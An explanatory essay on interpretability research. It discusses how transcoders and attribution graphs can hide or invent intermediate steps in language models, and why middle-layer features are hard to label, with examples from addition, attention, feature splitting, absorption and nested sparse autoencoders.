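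These graphs lack an important link. The features for opposites seem to lead from "small" to "large" by changing where the model attends, which an attribution graph can't show, so the researchers had to infer the link and drew it as a dotted line.

### How the transcoder changes the middle

The number of intermediate steps in a graph also depends on the transcoder. On the capital-city analogy, the average path from a word of the prompt to the answer has 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. A path with two edges has one feature between the word and the answer, so these averages correspond to 1.3 and 2.7 features.

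These averages give more weight to stronger paths. Ameisen and colleagues first rescale the edges into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, then multiply the edges along a path to get its strength. If paths with two edges carried 70% of the influence and paths with three edges carried the rest, the average would be 2.3 edges.

Some of the steps that a cross-layer transcoder removes are repetitions, like the seven Copenhagen features. Removing them leaves fewer features to label and makes the trace more robust, since a chain of seven features breaks if a transcoder has failed to learn one of them. But the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features disappeared too, and it was not just repetition, because Copenhagen and Denmark are different concepts.

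The training objective helps to explain why this can happen. Its penalty on each active feature $i$ is proportional to

$$\tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\, a_i\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant and $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Consider a feature that writes equally long vectors to four layers. Their joint length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times that of one vector, so the penalty at most doubles. Four separate features, one in each layer, would cost four times as much as one. It is therefore cheap for an early feature to write directly what a later feature would otherwise have computed.

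*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network that computes a Boolean function in known steps. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes suggested sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

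The parallelogram constraint only partly prevents this. It limits when a cross-layer feature can be active, but not what the feature writes to later layers. A "_6 + _9" feature could write whatever the "sum ends in 5" feature would have written, and the sum feature would then be missing from the graph even if the model used one. That didn't happen in the graph for 36+59, but because it could, the absence of a middle feature is weak evidence that the model skips the step.

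Transcoders can also add features that the model doesn't have. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) started with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. A transcoder trained on random lists learned to do the same. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single list, with a 1 in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole list, although the network processes it like any other. Using this feature still gives the correct output, and training penalizes one active feature less than three.

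Olah calls these results very preliminary, and they come from a one-layer example, but they show why the longer graph isn't necessarily the right one. A per-layer transcoder has to match the model after every layer, which limits how much its computation can differ from the model's, but it can still reach the same result differently within a layer.

### Intermediate steps without transcoders

Transcoders can hide steps or invent features, but methods that don't use them also find intermediate steps. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from the model's own neurons. On the Dallas question, steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas" in Llama 3.1 8B reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Steering several other groups left "Austin" above 94%. When the researchers steered a group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas"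 with 93.4% probability, as if it had found the state but not gone on to the capital. But the "Dallas Texas" group combines the city and the state, so this experiment doesn't separate those two steps.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens to examine how a trained model answers questions that link one entity to a second and the second to a third. By layer 5, the model already gave the second entity a high probability at the position of the first relation, and the researchers describe this layer as the transition between the two steps. A transformer runs through its layers only once for each token, so if the second entity becomes available too late, no layers are left to look up the third.

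*Verbalizable Representations* gives a broader view of the middle layers using the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the residual stream at a given layer makes the model more likely to output, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens found "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In the final few layers, the lens mainly showed the next token.

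When the researchers suppressed the representations that this lens identifies, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This is the most direct evidence that models need these representations for some tasks but not others. It is less clear where in the model they begin, because the lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third. The concepts may not have formed by then, or the lens may be unable to read them there.

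### Checking whether a step is real

Even when a middle feature is real, it may lie on only one of several routes from input to output. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, his name activates features for discussions of basketball, which promote the answer. The "Michael Jordan" features also have direct edges to "basketball", carried by attention heads alone. In the addition graph, "_6 + _9" promotes numbers ending in 5 both directly and through the sum features. A path through a middle feature doesn't show that the model depends on that feature, so researchers have to test this by intervening.

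Some of these interventions test less than they seem to, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed activations in place up to a chosen layer, which blocks knock-on effects before that point. Changes to features before that layer therefore match the graph's direct effects automatically, so the researchers treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. The output "Sacramento" is thus better evidence for the Texas step than the drop in "Texas" activation after "Dallas" is inhibited.

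Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically by removing features one at a time and comparing the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put the effects in exactly the right order. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of edges are therefore less trustworthy than single edges, which is a particular problem for features in the middle because they often influence the answer through several other features.

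The published examples were also chosen from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas, addition and antonym circuits all come from that quarter.

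## Why do examples and predicted tokens say less about a middle feature?

Researchers label a feature mostly from the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, and both are less informative for features in the middle of the model. Interventions can show that such a feature affects the answer, but not how to label it. The feature's edges in the attribution graph can supply some of the missing information, but not when the feature works by changing where the model attends.

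### Examples that fit several labels

The examples of an input feature share a word, which is easy to see, but those of an abstract feature share a situation or a relation, and any passage contains many of these. For example, one abstract feature is active on the first letter or two of an unfinished acronym in brackets. Its examples also share capital letters, an opening bracket and probably a formal style, since people define acronyms in formal writing. The labels "capitals after a bracket", "abbreviations" and "technical writing" would therefore fit many of the same excerpts.

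To choose between these labels, a researcher needs a text that fits some of them but not others, such as a list item marked "(A)", which has a bracket and a capital letter but no acronym. The visualization is a poor place to find one because its texts are selected for activating the feature. The tokens without highlights give some evidence of what doesn't activate the feature, but they may not include the most useful near misses.

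Sometimes the examples have hardly anything in common. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the first letter of various strings of capitals that don't seem to be acronyms. Their best clue was the list of tokens it suppresses most, which look like pieces of acronyms, so they tentatively labelled the feature as suppressing acronyms.

### The mistakes that addition exposed

Researchers usually can't tell how often such labels are wrong, because they have nothing to check them against. Addition is an exception, since researchers can record what a feature does on every two-digit sum. Ameisen and colleagues report making "numerous mistakes" when they labelled Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features from text examples alone, but they give no count.

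In one case, they took a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of what followed it in the texts. The mistake is understandable, because the correct sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The feature also directly promotes numbers ending in 5, so its list of promoted tokens supports the wrong label. The two labels differ only on other sums that end in 5, such as 7+8 or 1+4, where a "_6 + _9" feature is inactive.

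Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 1,000 end in 5, and only 200 of those add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. If the feature's examples were plain sums, a reader would soon notice that they all had those two final digits. But ordinary text may not show the numbers being added. The journal citation from the previous section includes the volume number 36 but not the 1959 that the model adds to it.

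The researchers also struggled to tell apart features that estimate a number's size at different levels of precision. These features cover ranges that vary in width from 2 to 50. Suppose one feature is active for sums from 87 to 97 and another for sums from 72 to 112. If both are strongest near 92, their top examples will look the same, and the difference will appear only in the weaker examples.

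Some numbers are also more common in text than others, which can make a feature look more selective than it is. Suppose a feature responds equally to every number from 26 to 34, but 30 makes up 60% of those numbers in the corpus because people like round figures. About 12 of 20 random examples would then contain 30, and "30" would seem a reasonable label.

The full set of sums resolves all of these confusions. For each feature, the researchers drew an operand plot, a grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, in which the shade of each cell shows the feature's activation at the "=". Different kinds of feature produce different patterns:

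| What activates the feature | Pattern in the plot |
|---|---|
| The second number ends in 9 | Ten parallel stripes |
| The sum ends in 5 | 20 parallel diagonal lines |
| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Separate points at regular intervals |
| The sum is near 92 | One diagonal band, as wide as the feature is imprecise |

A "_6 + _9" feature and a "sum ends in 5" feature look very different on a grid of number pairs. The grid includes every pair exactly once, so common numbers have no more weight than rare ones, and the empty cells show where a feature is inactive.

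Some addition features are hard to label even with a complete plot, because their plots are irregular and look like mixtures of these patterns. The researchers put them in a miscellaneous class. These features had less influence on the model's answers.

Few other domains allow such a plot. In these prompts, only two things vary, each takes 100 values, and everyone knows how they determine the answer. There is no comparable grid for a feature involved in refusing harmful requests, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different prompts of just ten tokens. Researchers would have to choose a few properties to put on the axes, and they would already need a good idea of what the feature responds to in order to choose well.

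For narrow tasks, testing a feature for opposites on a grid of adjectives and languages could show whether it depends on the adjective, the language or neither, but it wouldn't show what else activates the feature.

Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for "dozens of gradations of refusal features" than for addition. They suspect that labels such as "harmful request" and "notions of largeness" group together features with specialised roles at different depths. This seems likely, given that they confused a lookup step with its result even in arithmetic, where the right answer is never in doubt.

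### What logit effects leave out

A feature's logit effects come from its decoder vectors and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts the final residual stream into logits. For feature $i$ in layer $\ell_i$ of a cross-layer transcoder, they are

$$\mathbf{e}_i = W_U \sum_{\ell \ge \ell_i} W_{\text{dec},\,i}^{\ell_i \to \ell}$$

The result has one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the viewer lists the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term.

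The formula counts only the feature's direct effect on the logits. Later features also read from the residual stream, and they may respond to parts of it that the unembedding matrix ignores. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers, where the first is the logit for "large" and the second is the logit for "cold". A middle feature that writes $(0, 0, 2)$ has no direct effect on either logit. But if a later feature reads the third number and writes $(3, 0, 0)$ for each unit of it, the middle feature indirectly raises the logit for "large" by 6.

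In a real model, few logit effects are exactly zero. The viewer ranks the vocabulary by these effects, so every feature has a list of top tokens, even if its effect on all of them is negligible. A researcher may then look for a pattern in what is mostly noise.

Ameisen and colleagues find that logit effects become less interpretable the further a feature is from the last layer. They don't expect these effects to describe a feature perfectly, because the feature also has indirect effects through the rest of the model. Those indirect effects depend on the prompt, and a fixed list of predicted tokens can't reflect that. For example, the "_6 + _9" feature feeds features for sums ending in 15, 25, 35 and so on. Which of these becomes active probably depends on the features for the sum's size.

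The list also leaves out the effects of attention. A feature at an earlier token can affect the output only if attention heads carry what it writes to the final position, and each head transforms that information on the way. The feature may therefore promote different tokens at the final position than the ones on its list.

The list of tokens a feature promotes can be hard to interpret. For one of the basketball discussion features in the Michael Jordan prompt, the top tokens include "tip", "guard", "lottery" and "Lithuania". These fit basketball if the reader knows about tip-offs, the draft lottery and Lithuania's enthusiasm for the sport, but "basketball" isn't among the top tokens shown. On this prompt, the feature has a slightly negative edge to the output "basketball", at −0.012. Its edge to "football" is −0.045, and its edges to hockey, baseball and soccer are similar. The feature could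 still favour basketball by lowering the other sports' logits more, because a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

### Adding up the indirect effects

An attribution graph can account for indirect effects, because it contains the paths through later features. Ameisen and colleagues start from the rescaled edges that they used to measure path lengths, in which the edges into each node are all positive and add up to 1. Let $A_{ts}$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. Multiplying the matrix $A$ by itself gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The total influence is

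$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because the graph has no loops.

Suppose a middle feature F supplies 0.1 of a logit's input directly. It also supplies 0.8 of the input of an output feature G, and G supplies the other 0.9 of the logit's input. With rows for targets and columns for sources, both in the order F, G, logit, the matrices are

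$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.82 & 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The path through G contributes $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, so F's total influence on the logit is 0.82. Its direct effect accounts for only 0.1 of that, or about an eighth. A researcher who looked at direct effects alone would conclude that F hardly mattered. (The remaining 0.2 of G's input comes from nodes that the example leaves out.)

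Ameisen and colleagues checked this measure against the original model by removing each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. Total influence predicted the size of the change better than the direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. The comparison covers features at all depths, so it doesn't show how much more the direct edge misses for middle features.

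In the acronym graph, most of the effect of the "Analytics" features on "DAG" goes through the letter features, which are in layer 13 and above. The researchers suppressed each "Analytics" feature up to a chosen layer, which blocks knock-on effects before that point. As expected from the graph, suppression had the most effect when the chosen layer came before the letter features, so that they could still change in response. The label "Analytics" depends little on knowing this indirect effect, because it comes from the word itself. An abstract feature has no such word, so its indirect effects matter more for labelling.

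Total influence still measures only how important F is, not what it contributes, so we can't get a label from it. It also ignores the signs of the edges, so opposing effects add up instead of cancelling. If F raises the logit through one path and lowers it through another, each with a strength of 0.4, its total influence is 0.8 even though its net effect is zero.

### Neighbours with unclear labels

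When a feature's own examples and promoted tokens are ambiguous, the features it connects to may have clearer labels. Checking these connections could have prevented the mistake about "_6 + _9", for instance. A feature for sums ending in 5 receives input from several lookup features, including "_7 + _8", while a "_6 + _9" feature receives input from features for numbers ending in 6 or 9.

But this depends on the neighbours having the right labels. If researchers mistake "_6 + _9" for a sum feature, its edge to the real sum feature looks like one sum feature amplifying another, like the chain of Copenhagen features. Their account of the graph then leaves out the step that does the addition.

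The neighbours of a feature in the middle of a model are often abstract too. In the 18-layer model, a feature in layer 13 promotes the names of games. Ameisen and colleagues listed its strongest connections, ranked by virtual weight, which is the part of an edge's weight that is the same on every prompt. Of the 20 earlier features on the list, nine are labelled "Unclear", all of them in layers 7 to 11. None of the 20 later features, in layers 14 to 16, has that label.

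The list isn't quite a fair sample of the feature's neighbours. Two features can have a large virtual weight without ever being active on the same text, in which case the connection never affects anything. The researchers therefore also ranked the connections by a weight that takes account of how often features are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

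Here $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution.

With this ranking, none of the 20 earlier features is "Unclear". They include features for board games, card games and explanations of rules, which fit the label well. But 11 of the 20 are layer-1 features for things like the token "play", the word "of" or a comma, and a comma is little evidence of a link to games. The ranking also depends heavily on which features are active together, so a connection with a tiny virtual weight can rank near the top. An attribution graph avoids unused connections, since all its features are active, but it shows a feature's neighbours on only one prompt.

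### Features that work through attention

A feature that affects the answer by changing where a head attends has no edge for that effect, because the graph freezes attention patterns.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question that asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this answer to the "B" in the question and to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". This explains how the letter reached the output, but not why the model chose B over A or C.

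The researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these "correct answer" features play a crucial role. They are hard to label from the usual evidence. The correct option can be a year, a name or anything else, so the examples have no word in common. The correct letter changes from question to question, so no fixed list of promoted tokens could contain the right one. The graph also has no edge for the features' effect on attention.

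Later that year, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing effects to attribution graphs. A head decides where to attend by computing a score for each earlier position. The score depends on the residual stream at the position that is attending, $\mathbf{x}_q$ (the query), and at the position it may attend to, $\mathbf{x}_k$ (the key). If each residual stream is a sum of feature vectors $\mathbf{v}$ multiplied by their activations $a$, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of features:

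$$\mathbf{x}_q^{T} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a_j\, \mathbf{v}_i^{T} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{v}_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

$W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head, while $i$ runs over the features at the query position and $j$ over those at the key position. Suppose a feature for "a multiple-choice answer comes next" has an activation of 2 at the query, "correct answer" has an activation of 3 at the key, and their weight is 0.5. Together they add 3 to the score. If either is inactive, the pair adds nothing. An ordinary edge represents the effect of a single source, so it can't capture what a "correct answer" feature does here.

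On the multiple-choice question, a fairly small group of heads carries the information about "B" to the end of the prompt. Their scores suggest they tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B. In two further experiments, they also activated these features on option A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer support the mechanism. But they could not fully trace how the model recognises the correct option, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

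The cleanest test used the prompt about Aunt Sally. Features for the names of aunts and uncles are active on "Sally", and they help heads at the second "Aunt" find the name. Kamath and colleagues removed these features only where they enter the attention scores of selected heads, about 3% to 10% of the total. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The removal didn't change what the heads could copy from "Sally", so the effect must have come from where they attended.

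The same method fills the gap that Lindsey and colleagues had to mark with a dotted line in the graph for opposites. In the French version of the prompt, a limited group of heads carries information from "small" features to "large" features, and the "opposite" features at the end of the prompt act partly by helping determine where those heads attend. Inhibiting the "opposite" features made "grand" (large) much less likely, and the model began to predict words similar to "petit" (small), such as "peu" and "faible".

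Attention can also make a feature's neighbours misleading. When Haiku is given a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow, it outputs "yes", and a feature for plausible properties of things is active. If "yellow" is replaced with "red", it outputs "no", and a feature for discordant statements is active instead. Both features receive strong input from features on the word "banana", many of them fairly generic noun features. These inputs differ slightly between the two prompts, but the differences don't explain why one feature is active rather than the other.

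The two features differ in which heads carry their input. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour matches, and others when it doesn't. Someone who labelled the two features from their upstream neighbours alone would have had little reason to give them opposite meanings. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one only in the input to these heads, the answer changed from yes to no.

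Explaining attention this way means considering many feature pairs, 10,000 for a single head if 100 features are active at each of two positions. Tracing edges through several layers is harder still because the number of possible routes multiplies at each layer. With ten heads per layer, information can go through any one head or none at each layer, which gives $11^5$, or 161,051, routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer, but they lose the linear edges through MLPs that transcoders provide.

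A high score doesn't guarantee attention, because a head divides its attention among positions according to their relative scores. A position with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the only other position scores 0, but only 5% if the other scores 6. Explaining why a head attended to one token can therefore require explaining why it didn't attend to the others. The method calculates the relevant scores, but researchers still have to search them by hand for the effects that matter.

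*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for a small number of interpretable components in the joint space of queries and keys. In large language models, it finds components for semantic categories and for binding, which is how a model tracks which items in a text belong together.

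## Do the features themselves match concepts that people have words for?

Some features may have no correct label for researchers to find. Researchers train a transcoder to reproduce the MLP's output with few active features, and this objective doesn't require the features to match human concepts. Some features, such as "digital", match a familiar concept anyway. When the match is poor, collecting more examples won't produce a good label.

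### One concept, several features

The more features a transcoder or sparse autoencoder has, the more specific they tend to be. A small dictionary (the full set of features) might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, where one feature is active on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L".

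Much of what a larger dictionary adds comes from splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that when researchers double the size of a dictionary, only a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. The others represent concepts similar to the old ones, but with fewer features active at once.

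Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a problem in itself, because both L features are easy to identify and the distinction may be useful. A reader can tell the L features apart by looking for capital letters in the highlighted tokens. But if a feature for opposites split into one for physical qualities and one for moral qualities, the reader would have to notice a difference between two sets of examples that have no word in common.

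### Features with holes

Sometimes a general feature remains but stops responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption". In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that is active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead.

The penalty on active features explains why this happens. Suppose the residual stream has one direction for "starts with S", $\mathbf{s}$, and another for the word "short", $\mathbf{w}$. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. On the token "short", the residual stream contains $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$. With a separate feature for each direction, both features have an activation of 1, so their total activity is 2. But the "short" feature could instead have the decoder vector $(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w})/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1. That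 feature can reproduce the sum alone:

$$\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w} = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Total activity falls from 2 to about 1.41 if the "starts with S" feature stays off. A negative weight on "short" in that feature's encoder vector is enough to keep it off. This doesn't reduce accuracy because "short" always begins with S, so the merged feature never adds the S direction to a word that doesn't start with S.

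Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, a small autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the autoencoder merged the two as just described.

After absorption, neither label is quite right, because "starts with S" has an unstated exception and "short" leaves out part of what the feature does. In the Gemma example, the "short" feature has only about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with the S direction, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. After the researchers removed the "short" feature's component along the S direction, switching the feature off no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the word's first letter.

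Ameisen and colleagues list absorption among the limitations of their method and give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. With such a feature, the attribution graph for a prompt about New York would have no node for US cities in general. A reader might conclude that the model hadn't used that concept, even if the "New York" feature was supplying it.

All of the hundreds of autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues examined showed absorption, and larger and sparser ones showed more of it. The researchers saw no obvious pattern by layer, although their measure works only up to layer 17 of 26, so absorption doesn't by itself explain why middle features are harder to label. But it is probably harder to detect in those features. Researchers can list the tokens that begin with S and check each one, but they have no list of all the texts on which a refusal feature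 should be active, so a text that the feature wrongly missed would look like one outside the concept.

### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Ameisen and colleagues tested how specific their features were using twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say during" feature would be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of them. The features also became less general as the transcoder got larger.

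They present this as an example of splitting, but a general feature that misses a few suitable prompts would fail the test too. A feature active on nine out of ten suitable prompts, with random exceptions, would have only a 28% chance of being active on all twelve. For most purposes, "say during" would still be an appropriate label for a feature active on eleven of them.

The test concerns output features, which are supposed to be easy to label. It suggests, but doesn't show, that abstract features are split too, since the training objective is the same and a concept such as opposition can vary in more ways than a single word can. Most of the features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual were active on all three of their prompts about opposites, which is some evidence against splitting. But those prompts were translations of one sentence, so they differed only in language.

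An equivalent test for an abstract feature would also be harder to set up. The model's output determines whether a prompt belongs in the "during" test. For a concept such as "notions of largeness", researchers would have to judge which prompts involve it, and the result would depend on their judgment.

### Mixed features

A feature can also combine things that people don't usually group together. In the graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one of the features grouped under his name is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues included it in the group because it helps to identify Jordan on this prompt. The label "Michael Jordan" is useful within the graph but describes the feature poorly. An accurate description would have to mention both, and no ordinary concept covers them.

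Other combinations make more sense. If two properties often occur together, a dictionary can use one fewer active feature by learning "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle" separately. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition, and it can happen even when the model treats the two properties independently. The label "red triangle" would then describe the feature accurately but wrongly suggest that the model has one concept instead of two.

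Even a feature with an obvious name may combine several concepts. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a first. The second autoencoder broke an "Einstein" feature down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

Most features aren't as odd as the "synergy" one, but Ameisen and colleagues say that human interpretations are typically "much too coarse" to account for a feature's precise activation profile. They count this as a major source of error, along with the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder doesn't reproduce. Those missing parts appear in the graph as error nodes, but a feature with a coarse label looks as though it has been explained.

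### Ten features along one curve

Some quantities vary continuously, and a dictionary has to cover them with separate features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, the last line has 42 so far, and the next word should be "aluminum". Adding a space and the word's eight letters would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model predicts a line break. To do this, it has to keep track of the line's current length, which isn't stated in its input.

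The researchers found ten features that together represent this count. One seems to be active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. For most counts, two features are active. A count of 50 therefore has no feature of its own, and the model's estimate depends on how active the neighbouring features are relative to each other.

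To see what the features were approximating, the researchers averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features are like points along this curve, and combining the two or three that are active closely approximates the positions between them. When the researchers replaced the part of the residual stream that represents one count with the part for another, the model's predictions of line breaks changed accordingly.

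The whole curve is easy to name because it represents the number of characters since the last line break. The individual features aren't easy to name, because a description like "roughly 35 to 55 characters into the line" is accurate but doesn't match a concept anyone has. Gurnee and colleagues found similar features in dictionaries of different sizes, so the limits aren't arbitrary. They reflect an efficient way to cover a curve. The addition features for sums "near 92" are similar.

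Before the researchers knew what to look for, they had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they couldn't tell from the activating examples how the features differed. The differences became clear only when they wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and plotted each feature's activation against the character count.

These features come from layers 1 and 2 and from a crosscoder, a kind of dictionary whose features span several layers, so they differ from the middle-layer transcoder features in the graphs of *Circuit Tracing*. They still fit that paper's definition of an abstract feature, because any word can occur 40 characters into a line. Gurnee and colleagues also report similar curves for other concepts with a natural order.

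Separate features can describe the computation correctly, but in many more pieces than it needs, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". Describing the curve instead takes fewer pieces, but researchers have to know which quantity to measure. They can count characters by computer, but if a model represented politeness or certainty along a similar curve, there would be no exact value to plot the features against. The team had first tried looking for the quantity directly, without features, but this didn't work well because they hadn't known to distinguish the current length of a line from its maximum width.

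### Concepts without words

In the cases so far, people have words for something close to what the feature represents. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article about an image classifier called GoogLeNet, raised the possibility that sometimes they don't. The classifier has several detectors for floppy ears, which seem to differ slightly in the droop and length of the ears they detect. The label "floppy ear" fits all of them but doesn't distinguish between them. Some familiar sights also have no good short name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. The article adds that a network might learn abstractions so alien to people that words couldn't describe them at all, and it recommends using typical examples instead of words to represent what a network has learned.

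This advice works better for images than for text. People can see how droopy ears are from several pictures, but they can read many text excerpts without seeing what the excerpts share, as the line-break features show. The alien abstractions are only a possibility, since the article doesn't identify any.

In a milder example from the addition study, one feature promotes what Ameisen and colleagues call "simple numbers", which are small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. "Round numbers" is close, but it wouldn't normally include 7. People can still see why these numbers might belong together, so a longer description is enough to label the feature.

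A feature that nobody can describe may represent a concept without a word, or it may be an accident of training. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that some of the less important addition features, which are roughly periodic and harder to interpret, may be artefacts of periodic patterns in how the model represents numbers. Researchers could investigate by training several dictionaries and checking whether such a feature recurs, as the line-position features did. Recurrence wouldn't be conclusive, because dictionaries with the same sparsity penalty could all learn the same artefact. Failure to recur would be a reason for doubt, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that even valuable features may not recur consistently across training runs.

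### Nested dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues think that the solution to splitting and absorption probably requires dictionaries in which general and specific features can coexist. Bussmann and colleagues built one for sparse autoencoders and named it after Matryoshka dolls, because it contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Their main version has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, training minimises the sum of the errors at all five sizes, plus a small auxiliary term:

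$$\sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

A small model trained on children's stories shows why this helps. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 features had one that was active on "she", "girl" and female names. In a version with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", because "Lily" now had its own feature. In a nested dictionary, the smallest group of features may not include the "Lily" feature. That group still has to reconstruct "Lily", so the general feature has to remain active on the name. The nested dictionary trained on this model did keep a general feature alongside the specific ones.

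They then compared the two designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which is in the middle of the model, with an average of 40 active features per token:

| | Standard | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The absorption rate is the share of tokens on which the first-letter feature does not activate and another feature supplies the letter instead. It counts only tokens whose first letter a simple classifier can read from the model's activations. The improvement is large, but reconstruction is slightly worse and training took about 50% longer.

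First letters are a property of the input, so they reveal little about abstract features. A more relevant test used 35 classification tasks on subjects such as sentiment, professions and news topics. For each task, the researchers picked the most relevant feature and measured how well it classified the examples. The nested dictionary did better than the standard one at every level of sparsity. Its features seem to correspond more closely to these broader categories.

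All these results come from autoencoders, so they don't show that a nested transcoder would produce better attribution graphs. Such a graph might also have more nodes, because a general feature and a specific one would both be active where one used to be enough. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes another hierarchical design.

### Accurate labels at an unwanted level

Bussmann and colleagues also had a language model write labels for 1,000 features and a judge predict from each label where the feature would be active. The nested features scored about the same as the standard ones despite the large drop in absorption, which is possible because a narrow feature can be just as easy to describe as a broad one.

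That helps answer much of the criticism of these dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues accept that each "during" feature may represent something interpretable, such as a particular kind of context in which "during" comes next. If one were active before historical periods and another before medical procedures, both would have accurate labels, and the only problem would be that they were less general than the researcher wanted.

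The reply is convincing for a clean split like the one between "l" and "L", but weaker for absorption. The label "US cities except New York and Los Angeles" is easy to understand, but the exceptions depend on which other features the dictionary learned, so the label partly describes the dictionary instead of the model. The reply also doesn't help with the "synergy" feature, which has no accurate label at any level.

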